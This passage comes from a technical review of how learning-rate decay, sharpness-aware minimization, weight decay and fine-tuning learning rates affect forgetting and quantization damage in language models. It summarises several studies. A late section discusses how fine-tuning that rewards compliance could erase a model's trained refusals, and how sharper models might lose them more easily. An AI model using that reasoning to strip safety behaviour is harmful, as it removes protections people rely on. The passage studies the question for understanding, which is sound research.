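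Those two models allow a cleaner comparison because they shared a pretraining run and a fine-tuning rate, and differed only in whether the learning rate decayed during mid-training. After fine-tuning, the undecayed model scored 54.7 on GSM8K and the decayed one 34.5, a gap that more than accounts for the difference in their averages. This looks like forgetting, but the test included eight worked examples before fine-tuning and only one after, so sensitivity to the prompt could explain part of it. At 1 billion parameters, the same pair differed by less than 2 points. Less decay probably helps adaptability a little in these models, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

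### Forgetting at equal learning

Watts and colleagues measured forgetting directly, using the learning-forgetting frontier. They trained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 tokens per parameter, a ratio at which catastrophic overtraining should be strong.

The first experiment varied the length of the decay in a WSD schedule that ended at 10% of the peak learning rate. A decay over the last 20% of training gave the best base model, but the best frontier after fine-tuning on code came from a decay over the last 5%, the shortest tested. The pattern was similar on other datasets. The best peak learning rate also differed between the base model and the fine-tuned model. Pretraining loss was lowest at a peak of $3\times10^{-4}$, but the frontier kept improving as the peak rose to $3\times10^{-3}$, ten times higher, under both cosine and WSD schedules.

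In both sweeps, the best value for retention was at the edge of the tested range, so a shorter decay or a higher peak might improve retention further. Watts and colleagues did not test a model with no decay. Their results support less decay, but if it were removed entirely, the loss in base-model quality could outweigh the reduction in forgetting.

In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Watts and colleagues compared the schedules directly and found a better frontier with WSD than with cosine after fine-tuning on code and on school mathematics. They had chosen the peak learning rates to suit cosine, so the comparison did not favour WSD on pretraining loss.

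The same choices made the models more tolerant of other changes to their weights. A higher peak learning rate reduced the damage from 4-bit quantization, and a 10% decay gave a better quantized model than the 20% decay that was best at full precision. Developers who plan to release compressed models therefore have a reason to test shorter decays even if they never fine-tune.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

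Watts and colleagues got their largest reductions in forgetting by changing the optimizer. At each step, SAM first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\epsilon_t = \rho\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\|}$$

where $\rho$ sets the distance (0.05 in these experiments). It computes a second gradient at $\theta_t+\epsilon_t$, then returns to $\theta_t$ and uses that second gradient for the real update. Computing two gradients per step roughly doubles the cost of training.

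In the 60-million-parameter comparison described earlier, SAM cut forgetting by 80% on code at the same fine-tuning loss. The advantage was smallest on Tülu-3, a general instruction dataset, perhaps because it resembles the pretraining text most closely. The advantage grew as pretraining went from 12 billion to 192 billion tokens, and it persisted in models of 20 million and 150 million parameters.

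Watts and colleagues compared SAM and AdamW models with the same pretraining loss and found that the SAM models still forgot less. This suggests that SAM does more than slow learning and so prevent overtraining, as stopping early would. On three of the five datasets, the AdamW models began to forget more as their pretraining loss fell to about 3.43, while the SAM models kept improving over the same range.

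Using SAM only during the decay phase of a WSD run also improved the frontier over ordinary decay, and it added about 10% to training compute instead of the 100% added by using SAM throughout. The learning rate fell in the same way in both runs, so decay need not cause all the forgetting that usually comes with it. A developer might be able to keep the lower pretraining loss that decay brings and avoid some of the fragility.

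### Results at one billion parameters

Watts and colleagues tested the short version of SAM on a larger model, OLMo-2-1B. They took the model after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and mid-trained it on another 50 billion, once with AdamW and once with SAM. Before fine-tuning, the two versions averaged 43.2 and 42.9 across ten benchmarks. They then fine-tuned both at a range of learning rates and compared them at matching fine-tuning loss. The SAM version's benchmark scores fell 31% less than the AdamW version's after fine-tuning on MetaMath (mathematics problems), 22% less after StackMathQA (mathematics questions from online forums), and 35% less after Tülu-3.

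The paper is inconsistent about a fourth dataset, MusicPile, which contains text about music. The results section describes SAM as more robust on all four datasets, but the conclusion states that it did not reduce forgetting on MusicPile. Neither the tables nor the text settles this, because the MusicPile results appear only in plots and the text gives percentages only for the other three datasets. The conclusion is safer to rely on because it explicitly reports an unfavourable result and lists it as an open problem. If the conclusion is right, the failure is notable because MusicPile was one of the two datasets on which SAM helped the 60-million-parameter models most.

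The quantization result is easier to check. The table gives scores before and after rounding to 4 bits.

| Mid-training | Average before | Average after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 43.2 | 38.9 | 44.0 | 21.6 |
| SAM | 42.9 | 40.6 | 42.5 | 35.2 |

Measured from the AdamW model's starting score of 43.2, SAM reduced the points lost after quantization from 4.3 to 2.6, or by 40%. But about four-fifths of that improvement came from GSM8K, and the reduction across the other nine benchmarks was only about 17%. SAM seems to have protected multi-step arithmetic far more than other abilities, at least under this method of quantization.

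Both mid-training runs used the same linear decay, so neither the 31% nor the 40% measures the effect of a schedule. Watts and colleagues provide direct evidence on peak learning rates and decay length, but only for models of up to 60 million parameters.

### The Marin experiment

Marin's *Experiment 950* points the other way. Marin is a project that develops language models in the open. An early version of its 8-billion-parameter model scored well on MMLU but followed instructions very badly after fine-tuning, although the same recipe had worked for OLMo and Llama 3. A much higher fine-tuning learning rate solved many of the problems, and the team also fixed some bugs in how it formatted conversations. Marin had used WSD-type schedules, while OLMo and Llama 3 had used cosine, and its model had unusually large weights. The team suspected that these facts were connected.

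Three models with 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens, reached very similar pretraining losses. The researchers then fine-tuned them with the same recipe and scored four runs of each on AlpacaEval.

| Pretraining schedule | Peak rate | Mean AlpacaEval score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSD | $10^{-3}$ | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Cosine | $10^{-3}$ | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Cosine | $3\times10^{-4}$ | 1.10 | 0.21 |

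The WSD model had the largest weights and the lowest score. Its training loss was also slightly higher throughout fine-tuning. The experiment's report calls the first schedule "linear" in one place and "WSD" in another. WSD is more plausible, because the team found that weight size closely followed the total learning rate over the run, and a linear schedule would have had about the same average rate as a cosine schedule with the same peak.

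The scores are so low that they are hard to interpret. If they are percentages of the usual 805 prompts, the three models won about five, seven and nine comparisons on average. The gap between WSD and the low-rate cosine model is larger than chance would normally produce across four runs. Comparing WSD with cosine at the same peak is a fairer test of the schedule, but that gap is not clearly larger than chance would produce.

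Marin's explanation is still plausible. Many layers in a language model feed into a normalization step that removes the overall scale of their output. If such a layer has weights $W$, multiplying them by a constant $c$ changes nothing, so

$$f(cW+\Delta) = f\!\left(W+\frac{\Delta}{c}\right)$$

An update $\Delta$ has half the effect on weights that are twice as large. A fine-tuning learning rate that suits a model with small weights would then be too low for one with large weights, which would learn less and forget less. At a fixed fine-tuning rate, an undecayed model could therefore appear harder to adapt and better at retaining old skills only because its weights are larger.

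This can't fully explain the results of Watts and colleagues. They compared models at equal fine-tuning loss, which removes much of the effect of a badly chosen learning rate. In a separate test, they added random noise scaled to the size of each layer's weights, and models with higher peak learning rates still degraded less.

### Weight decay as a rival explanation

Han and colleagues found the same reversal between base and fine-tuned models without changing the learning rate schedule. They pretrained models of 0.5 billion to 4 billion parameters with different strengths of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on reasoning tasks. With 20 tokens per parameter, the best strength for later fine-tuning was 1.0 in all four groups of models, compared with the usual 0.1. With 140 tokens per parameter, it was 0.3.

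The last case resembles the findings of Yano and colleagues. A strength of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, 2.609, compared with 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0, but both stronger settings did noticeably better after fine-tuning. All of these models had decayed the learning rate to zero, so changing another setting can make a model more adaptable even when its learning rate fully decays.

Weight decay also complicates the explanation based on weight size. Stronger weight decay makes the weights smaller and a high constant learning rate makes them larger, yet both seem able to improve adaptability when fine-tuning suits the model. Both changes shorten the timescale $1/(\eta\lambda)$ over which old updates fade, but neither group tested whether this matters.

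Han and colleagues suggest three other reasons why models pretrained with stronger weight decay performed better after fine-tuning. A linear classifier could more easily identify sentiment and topic from these models' internal representations. The models also overfitted their training data less, and their attention layers had a simpler, lower-rank structure. The experiments don't show that any of these differences caused the improvement.

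More adaptable models tended to score higher on general benchmarks after fine-tuning, but in some cases they had also lost more relative to their own scores before fine-tuning. In a safety task, Han and colleagues mixed 300 to 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions. Stronger weight decay generally helped on this task too. The task measured how well models learned safe behaviour, but it included no later training that could undo that behaviour.

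### Whether each model had a fair chance

These disagreements depend heavily on how each team chose its fine-tuning settings. Marin used one recipe for every model, which probably disadvantaged the one with the largest weights. In their main results, Han and colleagues used one learning rate for all models of a given size. They later fine-tuned four of the models on two datasets, using three learning rates, three batch sizes and three strengths of weight decay, and stronger weight decay in pretraining gave better results throughout. That is reassuring, but the learning rates covered only a sixfold range, and the test included only models pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, not those pretrained on 140.

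Yano and colleagues tuned much more widely and gave every model the same set of rates to choose from. The selected rates partly support Marin's explanation, since in the first comparison at 1 billion parameters, the WSO model did best at $3\times10^{-4}$ and all six decayed models did best at $10^{-4}$. But they chose each rate by its AlpacaEval score, which also counts towards the average. In the mid-training comparison at 8 billion parameters, this method selected $10^{-6}$ for WSO and $10^{-4}$ for the runner-up. A hundredfold difference in rate could easily explain why one did better on old skills and the other on instructions. It is also unclear exactly which rates they tried, since some of the selected rates, including $3\times10^{-4}$, are missing from the paper's list.

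Watts and colleagues ran the fairest comparison. They tried more than 40 fine-tuning learning rates on their small models and compared forgetting between models that had learned the new task equally well. This makes their finding about shorter decay more convincing than the others, even though the models were tiny. Springer and colleagues tuned each checkpoint for the new task, which is a fair way to compare adaptability, but it makes forgetting harder to compare because the models can differ in how much they learned.

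The fine-tuning learning rate may matter more to a developer than the choice between these pretraining schedules. Someone who switches to a base model pretrained with less decay but keeps the old fine-tuning recipe could easily get Marin's result instead of the gain that Yano and colleagues found.

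## Whether decay makes a model fragile by making it sharper

The usual explanation for why less decay reduces forgetting is that training at a low learning rate can settle in a narrow part of the loss landscape, where the loss rises steeply if the weights move. Fine-tuning then moves the weights, and the model forgets more than it would have in a flatter part. This explanation extends to safety only if four claims hold: the learning rate limits how sharp a model can become, decay therefore makes models sharper, sharper models forget more, and refusals disappear in the same way as general skills. There is good evidence that decay sharpens models and weaker evidence that the sharpening causes forgetting. None of the experiments behind these two claims measured refusals.

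### From curvature to forgetting

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with entries $H_{ij} = \partial^2\mathcal{L}/\partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j$. It describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. For a model with a billion weights it has $10^{18}$ entries, so researchers estimate summaries of it. Sharpness usually means its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, which is the curvature in the most steeply curved direction. Some papers instead use the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, which is proportional to the average curvature across directions.

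Watts and colleagues use the Hessian to estimate forgetting. If later training moves the weights by $\Delta$, the pretraining loss becomes approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta+\Delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)^\top\Delta + \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta$$

After a long pretraining run the gradient should be close to zero, which leaves

$$F \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta = \tfrac12\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\Delta^\top H\,\Delta}{\|\Delta\|^2}$$

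Forgetting is then half the squared distance moved times $\kappa$, the curvature in the direction of the move. If the weights move 0.5 units in a direction with a curvature of 0.4, the loss rises by 0.05. It would rise by 0.1 if only the curvature doubled, and by 0.2 if only the distance doubled.

The curvature $\kappa$ is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, and it equals $\lambda_{\max}$ only if the whole move lies along the sharpest direction. If that direction accounts for 1% of the squared distance, it contributes 1% of $\lambda_{\max}$ to $\kappa$.

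Ignoring the gradient is safest for a model whose learning rate has fully decayed. In the river valley picture, a model that stops training at its peak learning rate is still partway up the valley sides. Fine-tuning it at a low learning rate on text that resembles its pretraining data might let it settle toward the valley floor, which would lower its pretraining loss. This delayed decay, rather than flatness, could explain some of an undecayed model's apparent resistance to forgetting.

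### How the learning rate limits sharpness

On a parabola, gradient descent diverges once the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2. Full-batch gradient descent, which computes every gradient from the whole dataset, should therefore be unable to stay anywhere with a sharpness above $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that the sharpness of real networks climbs to this limit and remains there. They trained a small network on 5,000 images at a learning rate of 0.01, and its sharpness rose to the limit of 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction and the loss spiked, but training did not diverge. The sharpness hovered at or just above 200 while the loss kept falling over longer stretches. The paper calls the climb progressive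 sharpening and the hovering the edge of stability.

In the experiment closest to learning rate decay, the team trained a network at a rate of $2/200$ until its sharpness reached the limit, then cut the rate to $2/300$ at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped when it reached the new limit.

A lower learning rate raises the limit on sharpness, but something else has to push sharpness up towards it. In these networks, progressive sharpening had a strong upward effect. When Cohen and colleagues trained a standard image classifier with steps so small that no limit applied, its sharpness rose from about 6 to over 2,200. They could not explain why progressive sharpening happens. With cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, however, they found that sharpness typically fell at the very end of training, as the network became very confident in its answers. This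 drop is probably less relevant to pretraining on web text, where the next token often remains uncertain.

The table shows the limits for a schedule that decays from $3\times10^{-4}$ to a tenth of that.

| Optimizer | Limit on sharpness | At $3\times10^{-4}$ | At $3\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $2/\eta$ | 6,700 | 67,000 |
| Gradient descent with standard momentum of 0.9 | $3.8/\eta$ | 12,700 | 127,000 |
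| Adam with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ | $38/\eta$, on rescaled curvature | 127,000 | 1,270,000 |

With plain gradient descent, moving 0.003 units along the sharpest direction would raise the loss by 0.03 at the first limit and by 0.3 at the second, so the same move could raise the loss ten times as much after decay. Decaying the learning rate to zero removes the limit.

Language models train with Adam or similar optimizers, which complicates this. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients. If $P$ is the diagonal matrix of those estimates, the limit of $38/\eta$ applies to the largest eigenvalue of $P^{-1/2}HP^{-1/2}$, the preconditioned sharpness. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) confirmed this on image networks, but found that the ordinary sharpness usually kept rising. When the preconditioned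 sharpness crosses the limit, the weights oscillate and the gradients grow. Larger gradients raise $P$, which lowers the preconditioned sharpness again, and training continues into sharper regions. At higher learning rates, the weights tended to jump to a flatter region instead. Networks trained to the same loss at lower rates still ended up sharper, so the direction of the effect holds for Adam, but the factor of ten does not.

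The forgetting formula uses the ordinary Hessian, so limiting the preconditioned Hessian gives weaker protection against forgetting. That limit bounds the damage only if the measure of distance moved counts weights with large recent gradients more heavily. Fine-tuning usually starts with new gradient estimates from new data, so its updates are not necessarily smaller for the weights that mattered most in pretraining.

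With small random batches, sharpness settles below the limit, at a level that can't be predicted from the learning rate alone. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, attribute late-stage flatness to gradient noise rather than to the edge of stability. They trained models of 93 million and 170 million parameters at a constant rate. Sharpness fell early in training, the opposite of progressive sharpening. Later it depended on batch size, with batches of 0.49 million tokens leading to wider basins than batches of 7.8 million. In their theory, gradient noise is proportional to $\eta/B$, where $B$ is the batch size, and favours wide basins, while reducing it lets the model reach deeper ones.

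On both accounts, a lower learning rate should produce a sharper model. They differ when a developer instead keeps the rate constant and enlarges the batches towards the end of training, which also lowers the loss. If Zhou and colleagues are right, this would make the model sharper too, so avoiding decay would not protect it.

### What happens to sharpness during decay

Two groups have measured curvature in language models that differ only in their schedules. Yano and colleagues estimated the trace of the Hessian throughout pretraining in their one-billion-parameter models. It rose steadily under cosine and linear decay, rose under WSD once the decay began, and stayed lower without decay. By the end, the decayed models were about two to three times as sharp as those trained without decay, whether the team measured the loss on pretraining text or on fine-tuning data.

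Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, with separate decays starting from several points in the run. Both the largest eigenvalue and the trace surged whenever the rate fell. The largest eigenvalue also rose for a while during the constant phase, but the others stayed small until decay, when all of the 25 largest increased. The number of sharp directions matters for forgetting because fine-tuning is much more likely to move the weights along one of many sharp directions than along a single one.

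Researchers studying larger models have mostly had to use checkpoints that developers released. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) examined five language models. They added tiny random noise to every weight and measured the change in next-token predictions with KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Sharpness by this measure grew during pretraining in all five models. In SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion), it stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and jumped when the rate decayed. Both models used WSD, so the timing suggests that the jump came from the schedule rather than the steady accumulation of training tokens.

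The noise test measures something closer to the trace than to $\lambda_{\max}$. For small noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected divergence is about $\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(G)$, where $G$ is the Fisher information matrix, which is closely related to the Hessian for this kind of loss. Rofin and colleagues compared their measure with the true largest eigenvalue in a 14-million-parameter Pythia model, and the two moved closely together. This supports using the test as a proxy for $\lambda_{\max}$, but the relationship may not hold for Apertus, which is more than 500 times larger.

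Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, found the same pattern with a different measure. In GPT-style models trained with AdamW and WSD, warmup lowered the preconditioned sharpness, the constant phase held it near the limit, and decay let it rise. For larger models they used critical sharpness, which takes only five or six extra evaluations of the loss to measure. It is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, critical sharpness fell early and then rose through the rest of pretraining and mid-training. That model's learning rate was falling the whole time after warmup, so we can't tell from this result alone whether decay or longer training caused the rise.

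One experiment by Rofin and colleagues failed to confirm that decay increases sharpness. They resumed SmolLM3 from a late checkpoint and trained it for another 2,000 steps, keeping the rate at $2\times10^{-4}$ in one run and lowering it to zero over the last 1,000 steps in the other. Sharpness followed similar curves in both runs, and even declined slightly. They suspect that the training was too short, or that switching to a different pretraining dataset disturbed it.

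The short run seems the more likely reason. The decay covered about 2 billion tokens, while SmolLM3's original decay covered roughly a trillion. In both theories, the weights take time to move to a sharper region after the learning rate falls. Loss can drop much faster, because the noise in the steep directions settles within a few steps. A very brief decay might therefore capture a good part of the improvement in loss before much sharpening happens. That would fit Watts and colleagues' finding that the shortest decay they tried led to the least forgetting, but nobody has tested the idea directly.

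Together, the controlled runs are convincing evidence that decay raises sharpness, at least in models of up to a billion parameters. In theory, decaying the learning rate to zero removes any limit on sharpness, but the trace in Yano and colleagues' models rose only two- or threefold.

### Quantization as a test of fragility

Rounding the weights is a convenient way to test whether sharper models are more fragile, because it needs no further training. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that the damage from 4-bit rounding in SmolLM3 stayed roughly level for most of the constant phase, then rose steeply during decay. In the OLMo 2 models, the damage from 3-bit rounding grew slowly under cosine decay and rapidly under the steeper linear decay that followed.

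Earlier researchers had blamed the amount of training data. But in the 160-million-parameter runs, models that decayed after very different numbers of tokens ended with similar rounding errors. When an earlier comparison was repeated with WSD instead of cosine, rounding error also stopped growing with data at this size, and grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model. Data probably still matters in more extreme cases. Watts and colleagues studied models trained on up to 3,200 tokens per parameter, compared with about 600 here, and found that rounding did much more damage after longer pretraining.

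In the same experiments, rounding moved the weights less in models trained with lower peak learning rates, but it raised their loss more because the loss curved more steeply around those weights. Averaging checkpoints from a run with a constant learning rate gave flatter models than decay did. After 3-bit rounding, the averaged model matched or beat every decayed one, although it was worse at full precision.

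However, the learning rate at the end of training does not fully explain the damage from rounding. A cosine run with a higher peak learning rate had lower loss and smaller rounding errors than a WSD run, even though its rate was lower during the final phase. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues warn that the learning rate may not cause the damage directly.

### Whether sharper models forget more

Rofin and colleagues took checkpoints from different points in pretraining, fine-tuned each for 500 steps on Anthropic-HH, and measured how far its average score fell on six general benchmarks, including school science questions and common-sense reasoning. At high fine-tuning learning rates, later checkpoints lost more. For SmolLM3, the drop in score jumped at the point where the pretraining learning rate began to decay. The angle between the model's internal representations before and after fine-tuning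 was the same across checkpoints from the constant-rate phase, and it also jumped when decay began.

The timing suggests that sharpness and fragility are linked, but other things change at the same point. Developers often switch to curated data when the decay begins, so the data could account for part of the jump. Decayed checkpoints also tend to score higher before fine-tuning, so their scores have further to fall. Every checkpoint was fine-tuned for 500 steps, but sharper models may have changed more in those steps, in useful ways as well as harmful ones.

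Watts and colleagues tested the forgetting formula. They fine-tuned 60-million-parameter models on code, recorded how far and in which direction the weights had moved, and compared the predicted pretraining loss with the real one. The formula usually predicted more damage than occurred. It was close when the fine-tuning rate was small and pretraining was short, but overestimated the damage by more as either increased. It was also more accurate for models trained with SAM than for those trained with AdamW. The formula is therefore a rough upper bound, and it is loosest for large updates and heavily trained models, where forgetting is the greatest concern. Lowering this bound does not guarantee an equal reduction in the actual damage.

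They then measured the curvature in the direction that fine-tuning had taken. It rose with longer pretraining, though more slowly under SAM, and fell steadily as the peak learning rate increased. Forgetting followed the same pattern, which suggests that the flatter models forgot less because they were flatter, rather than because fine-tuning moved them a shorter distance. But this analysis did not include the length of the decay, so the evidence that shorter decays reduce forgetting comes from a different set of models than the evidence that curvature explains forgetting.

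Yano and colleagues report a correlation of $-0.709$ between sharpness before fine-tuning and the average score afterwards across their one-billion-parameter models. They acknowledge that the sample is small. With one model for each of the seven schedules, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 in size to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so this one falls short. The score also measures adaptability more than forgetting.

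#### The scale of the weights

Sharpness depends on both the function a network computes and how the network represents it. In a layer followed by normalization, multiplying the weights by $c$ leaves every prediction unchanged but divides the curvature by $c^2$. Weights 1.4 to 1.7 times as large would therefore make a model look two to three times as flat, the whole difference that Yano and colleagues measured. Weight size could plausibly explain that difference, given the large weights of Marin's WSD model.

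Watts and colleagues avoid most of this problem by making their comparisons at equal fine-tuning loss. Rescaling is also a poor explanation for a sudden jump during decay within a single run, because the weights would have to shrink just as suddenly.

#### The direction of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may also avoid the sharpest directions. In a model with $d$ weights, a random direction has an average curvature of $\mathrm{Tr}(H)/d$, which is much smaller than $\lambda_{\max}$ in a large network. How much the sharpest directions matter depends on the fine-tuning data.

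The same base model can be fragile or fairly robust depending on the data used to fine-tune it. Kalra and colleagues measured how large a fine-tuning step OLMo 2 7B could take before its loss on pretraining text rose. When the fine-tuning mixture was mostly mathematics, pretraining text was about ten times as sensitive to the step as the other tasks they checked. Adding pretraining text to the mixture reduced the sensitivity for most tasks, and the best balance came at about 70% pretraining text. When they trained the model on different mixtures for a billion tokens, about 60% pretraining text worked well for improving mathematics while preserving general knowledge.

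Their measure mixes two things, though. To second order, the largest harmless step is

$$\eta_c \approx \frac{2\,u^\top\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{PT}}}{u^\top H\,u}$$

where $u$ is the fine-tuning update, which the optimizer subtracts from the weights. The harmless step can be small because the curvature is high, or because the update barely follows the pretraining gradient. If the update runs against that gradient, even an infinitely small step does harm. Flattening the base model would not help in that case.

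#### What the evidence says about cause

Rofin and colleagues say that their results "technically cannot claim causality" between decay and sharpness. Controlled runs by Yano and colleagues and by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues provide much of the missing causal evidence. It is harder to tell whether sharpness makes decayed models forget, or whether decay changes something else that matters more.

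The strongest evidence that sharpness contributes to forgetting is that using SAM only during the decay phase reduced forgetting without any change to the schedule. SAM is designed to reduce sharpness, but it also changes every gradient, so it may affect what the model learns in other ways. Rofin and colleagues varied sharpness more directly in a toy network with 100 coordinates. They fine-tuned two runs from different levels of sharpness at the same learning rate, and the run that spent more time in sharp regions lost more of its old features. A toy network can show that the mechanism is possible, but not how much of the forgetting in a language model it explains.

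### Whether the argument extends to refusals

None of these experiments measured whether a model kept refusing harmful requests. Anthropic-HH does contain examples of harmless behaviour, but Rofin and colleagues used it for the later training that caused forgetting, not for the earlier training that could be forgotten.

The timing also differs for refusals, because most developers teach them after pretraining. The relevant sharpness is therefore that of the finished assistant, and post-training can change it. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured the damage from 3-bit rounding across SmolLM3's later training stages. It fell when the developers extended the model's context, rose sharply in mid-training, and fell again through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. If rounding damage is a fair guide to sharpness, a model's sharpness at the end of pretraining is a poor predictor of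 its sharpness when a user begins to fine-tune it. Watts and colleagues list preference training and reinforcement learning among the stages they have not studied.

Rofin and colleagues suggest that sharper models learn new features and lose old ones more readily. If that holds for safety training, decay that sharpens a base model could help it learn refusals from fewer examples but also make those refusals easier to remove. The net effect on a released model would be hard to predict.

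The forgetting formula needs a change too. Let $R$ be the loss on examples of correct refusals. After later training moves the weights by $\Delta$, the increase is about

$$R(\theta+\Delta)-R(\theta) \approx \nabla R(\theta)^\top\Delta + \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H_R\,\Delta$$

where $H_R$ is the Hessian of the refusal loss. It may look nothing like the Hessian of the pretraining loss, because refusals are a narrow behaviour that contributes almost nothing to the average over web text. The gradient may not be close to zero either. Safety training is short, and it often stops well before the refusal loss reaches a minimum.

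Fine-tuning that rewards compliance can then move the weights in the direction that raises the refusal loss fastest. Suppose the weights move 0.5 units, the slope of the refusal loss in that direction is 0.2, and the curvature is 0.4. The slope adds 0.1 to the refusal loss and the curvature adds 0.05. Making the model half as sharp would halve only the curvature's contribution, reducing the total from 0.15 to 0.125.

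## How the learning rate of later training controls what is overwritten

A developer who fine-tunes an existing model usually can't change how its pretraining ended, but can choose the learning rate for the new run. Lower rates generally leave more of the old abilities intact, but this may be only because the model learns less of the new task. To check, researchers have to compare models that have learned the new task equally well.

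### Forgetting at the same fine-tuning loss

Rofin and colleagues made this comparison with four base models of about one billion parameters: OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Gemma 3 and one of the Hubble models. They fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH at a range of learning rates until it overfitted, holding the rate constant after warmup so that the schedule's shape would not affect the results. During each run they tracked the training loss and the average score on six tests of general ability. Every run lost some general ability, and at any given training loss, the runs with higher learning rates had lost more.

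A low learning rate therefore does more than slow training. But two models with the same training loss have not necessarily learned the same amount. A low-rate run takes more steps to reach that loss and may see each example more often, so memorization could account for more of its low loss. Rofin and colleagues did not study how well the models handled new conversations, and they say they cannot recommend how to balance forgetting against performance on the new task.

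Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found the same pattern in models with only 6 million parameters. They pretrained the models at different learning rates until each reached a loss of 3.2 on English text, then fine-tuned them at different rates until each reached 3.2 on Spanish text. The models that forgot least had a high pretraining rate and a low fine-tuning rate. Lowering the fine-tuning rate helped less and less, until halving it doubled the number of steps without further reducing forgetting.

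### Why larger steps overwrite more

To see what changed inside the models, Rofin and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning rotated their internal representations. At a given layer, each token produces a vector of $d$ numbers. The team collected these vectors from the base model and the fine-tuned model, and found the $k$ directions along which each set varied most. If $Q_{\text{base}}$ and $Q_{\text{FT}}$ are the $k\times d$ matrices of those directions, the mean principal angle is

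$$\text{MPA} = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\arccos\,\sigma_i\!\left(Q_{\text{base}}\,Q_{\text{FT}}^\top\right)$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$th singular value of the product. The angle is zero if both models use the same set of directions and $\pi/2$ if the two sets are entirely perpendicular. It misses changes within the shared set, such as two features swapping places.

At the same training loss, higher learning rates rotated the representations by larger angles. Most of the difference appeared early in fine-tuning, while the training loss was still similar across rates. To explain this, Rofin and colleagues took individual steps from the first 100, moved the weights gradually from their values before each step to their values after it, and recorded the loss and the angle. On average, the loss fell quickly at first and then flattened out, while the angle grew roughly linearly. The later part of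 a large step therefore rotates the representations about as much as the earlier part but reduces the loss less.

Suppose a step of size $\alpha$ lowers the loss by $\alpha-\tfrac12\alpha^2$ and rotates the representations by $\alpha$. The rotation per unit of improvement is then

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\tfrac12\alpha^2} = \frac{1}{1-\tfrac12\alpha}$$

This is 2 for a step of 1, about 1.05 for a step of 0.1 and about 1.005 for a step of 0.01. The first tenfold cut in the rate nearly halves the rotation, and the next reduces it by only about 5%. This would explain the diminishing returns that Marek and colleagues found. The argument assumes that the rotations from successive steps add up, but some of the rotation cancels if large steps overshoot and the next ones move back.

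Rofin and colleagues reproduced the effect in their toy network with 100 coordinates, a regression model in which each coordinate stands for a feature. Its weights are the products $u_i v_i$ of two trainable numbers, and it minimizes

$$\tfrac12\,\|X(u\odot v)-Y\|^2$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the fine-tuning data and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The network starts with a set of pretrained features, only some of which the new task needs. There are fewer examples than coordinates, so many different sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Small and large steps both brought the training loss close to zero, but large steps erased much more of the features that only pretraining had used. The data alone did not determine what the network forgot, because step size influenced which of the perfect fits it reached.

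How far the weights move seems to be a poor guide to forgetting. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, measured this distance in several ways while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B. None of their measures clearly separated the runs that forgot catastrophically from those that did not. A developer therefore can't rely on the size of the weight change to detect forgetting, and has to test the old abilities directly.

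### When a low rate is enough

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, argue that many reports of severe forgetting come from needlessly high learning rates. They fine-tuned three models on MedCalc, a set of medical calculations based on patient notes, and kept the checkpoint that did best on that task. They measured general ability as the average score across benchmarks in areas such as instruction following, school mathematics and coding.

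| Model | MedCalc at $10^{-6}$ | MedCalc at $5\times10^{-6}$ | General at $10^{-6}$ | General at $5\times10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |
| Average | 53.4 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 38.1 |

On average, training at the lower rate gained 2.4 fewer points on MedCalc but lost 31 fewer points of general ability. Joshi and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they taught Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. A run with a lower rate and smaller batches scored 1 point lower on the new task but 9 points higher on the old abilities. Deng and Mihalcea (2025) also report in *Rethinking Table Instruction Tuning* that the learning rate strongly affects both new and general abilities in models fine-tuned to work with tables.

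Lin and colleagues support their result with a bound. If fine-tuning improves the new task by a fixed amount $\Delta$, the loss on old data rises by at most

$$k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

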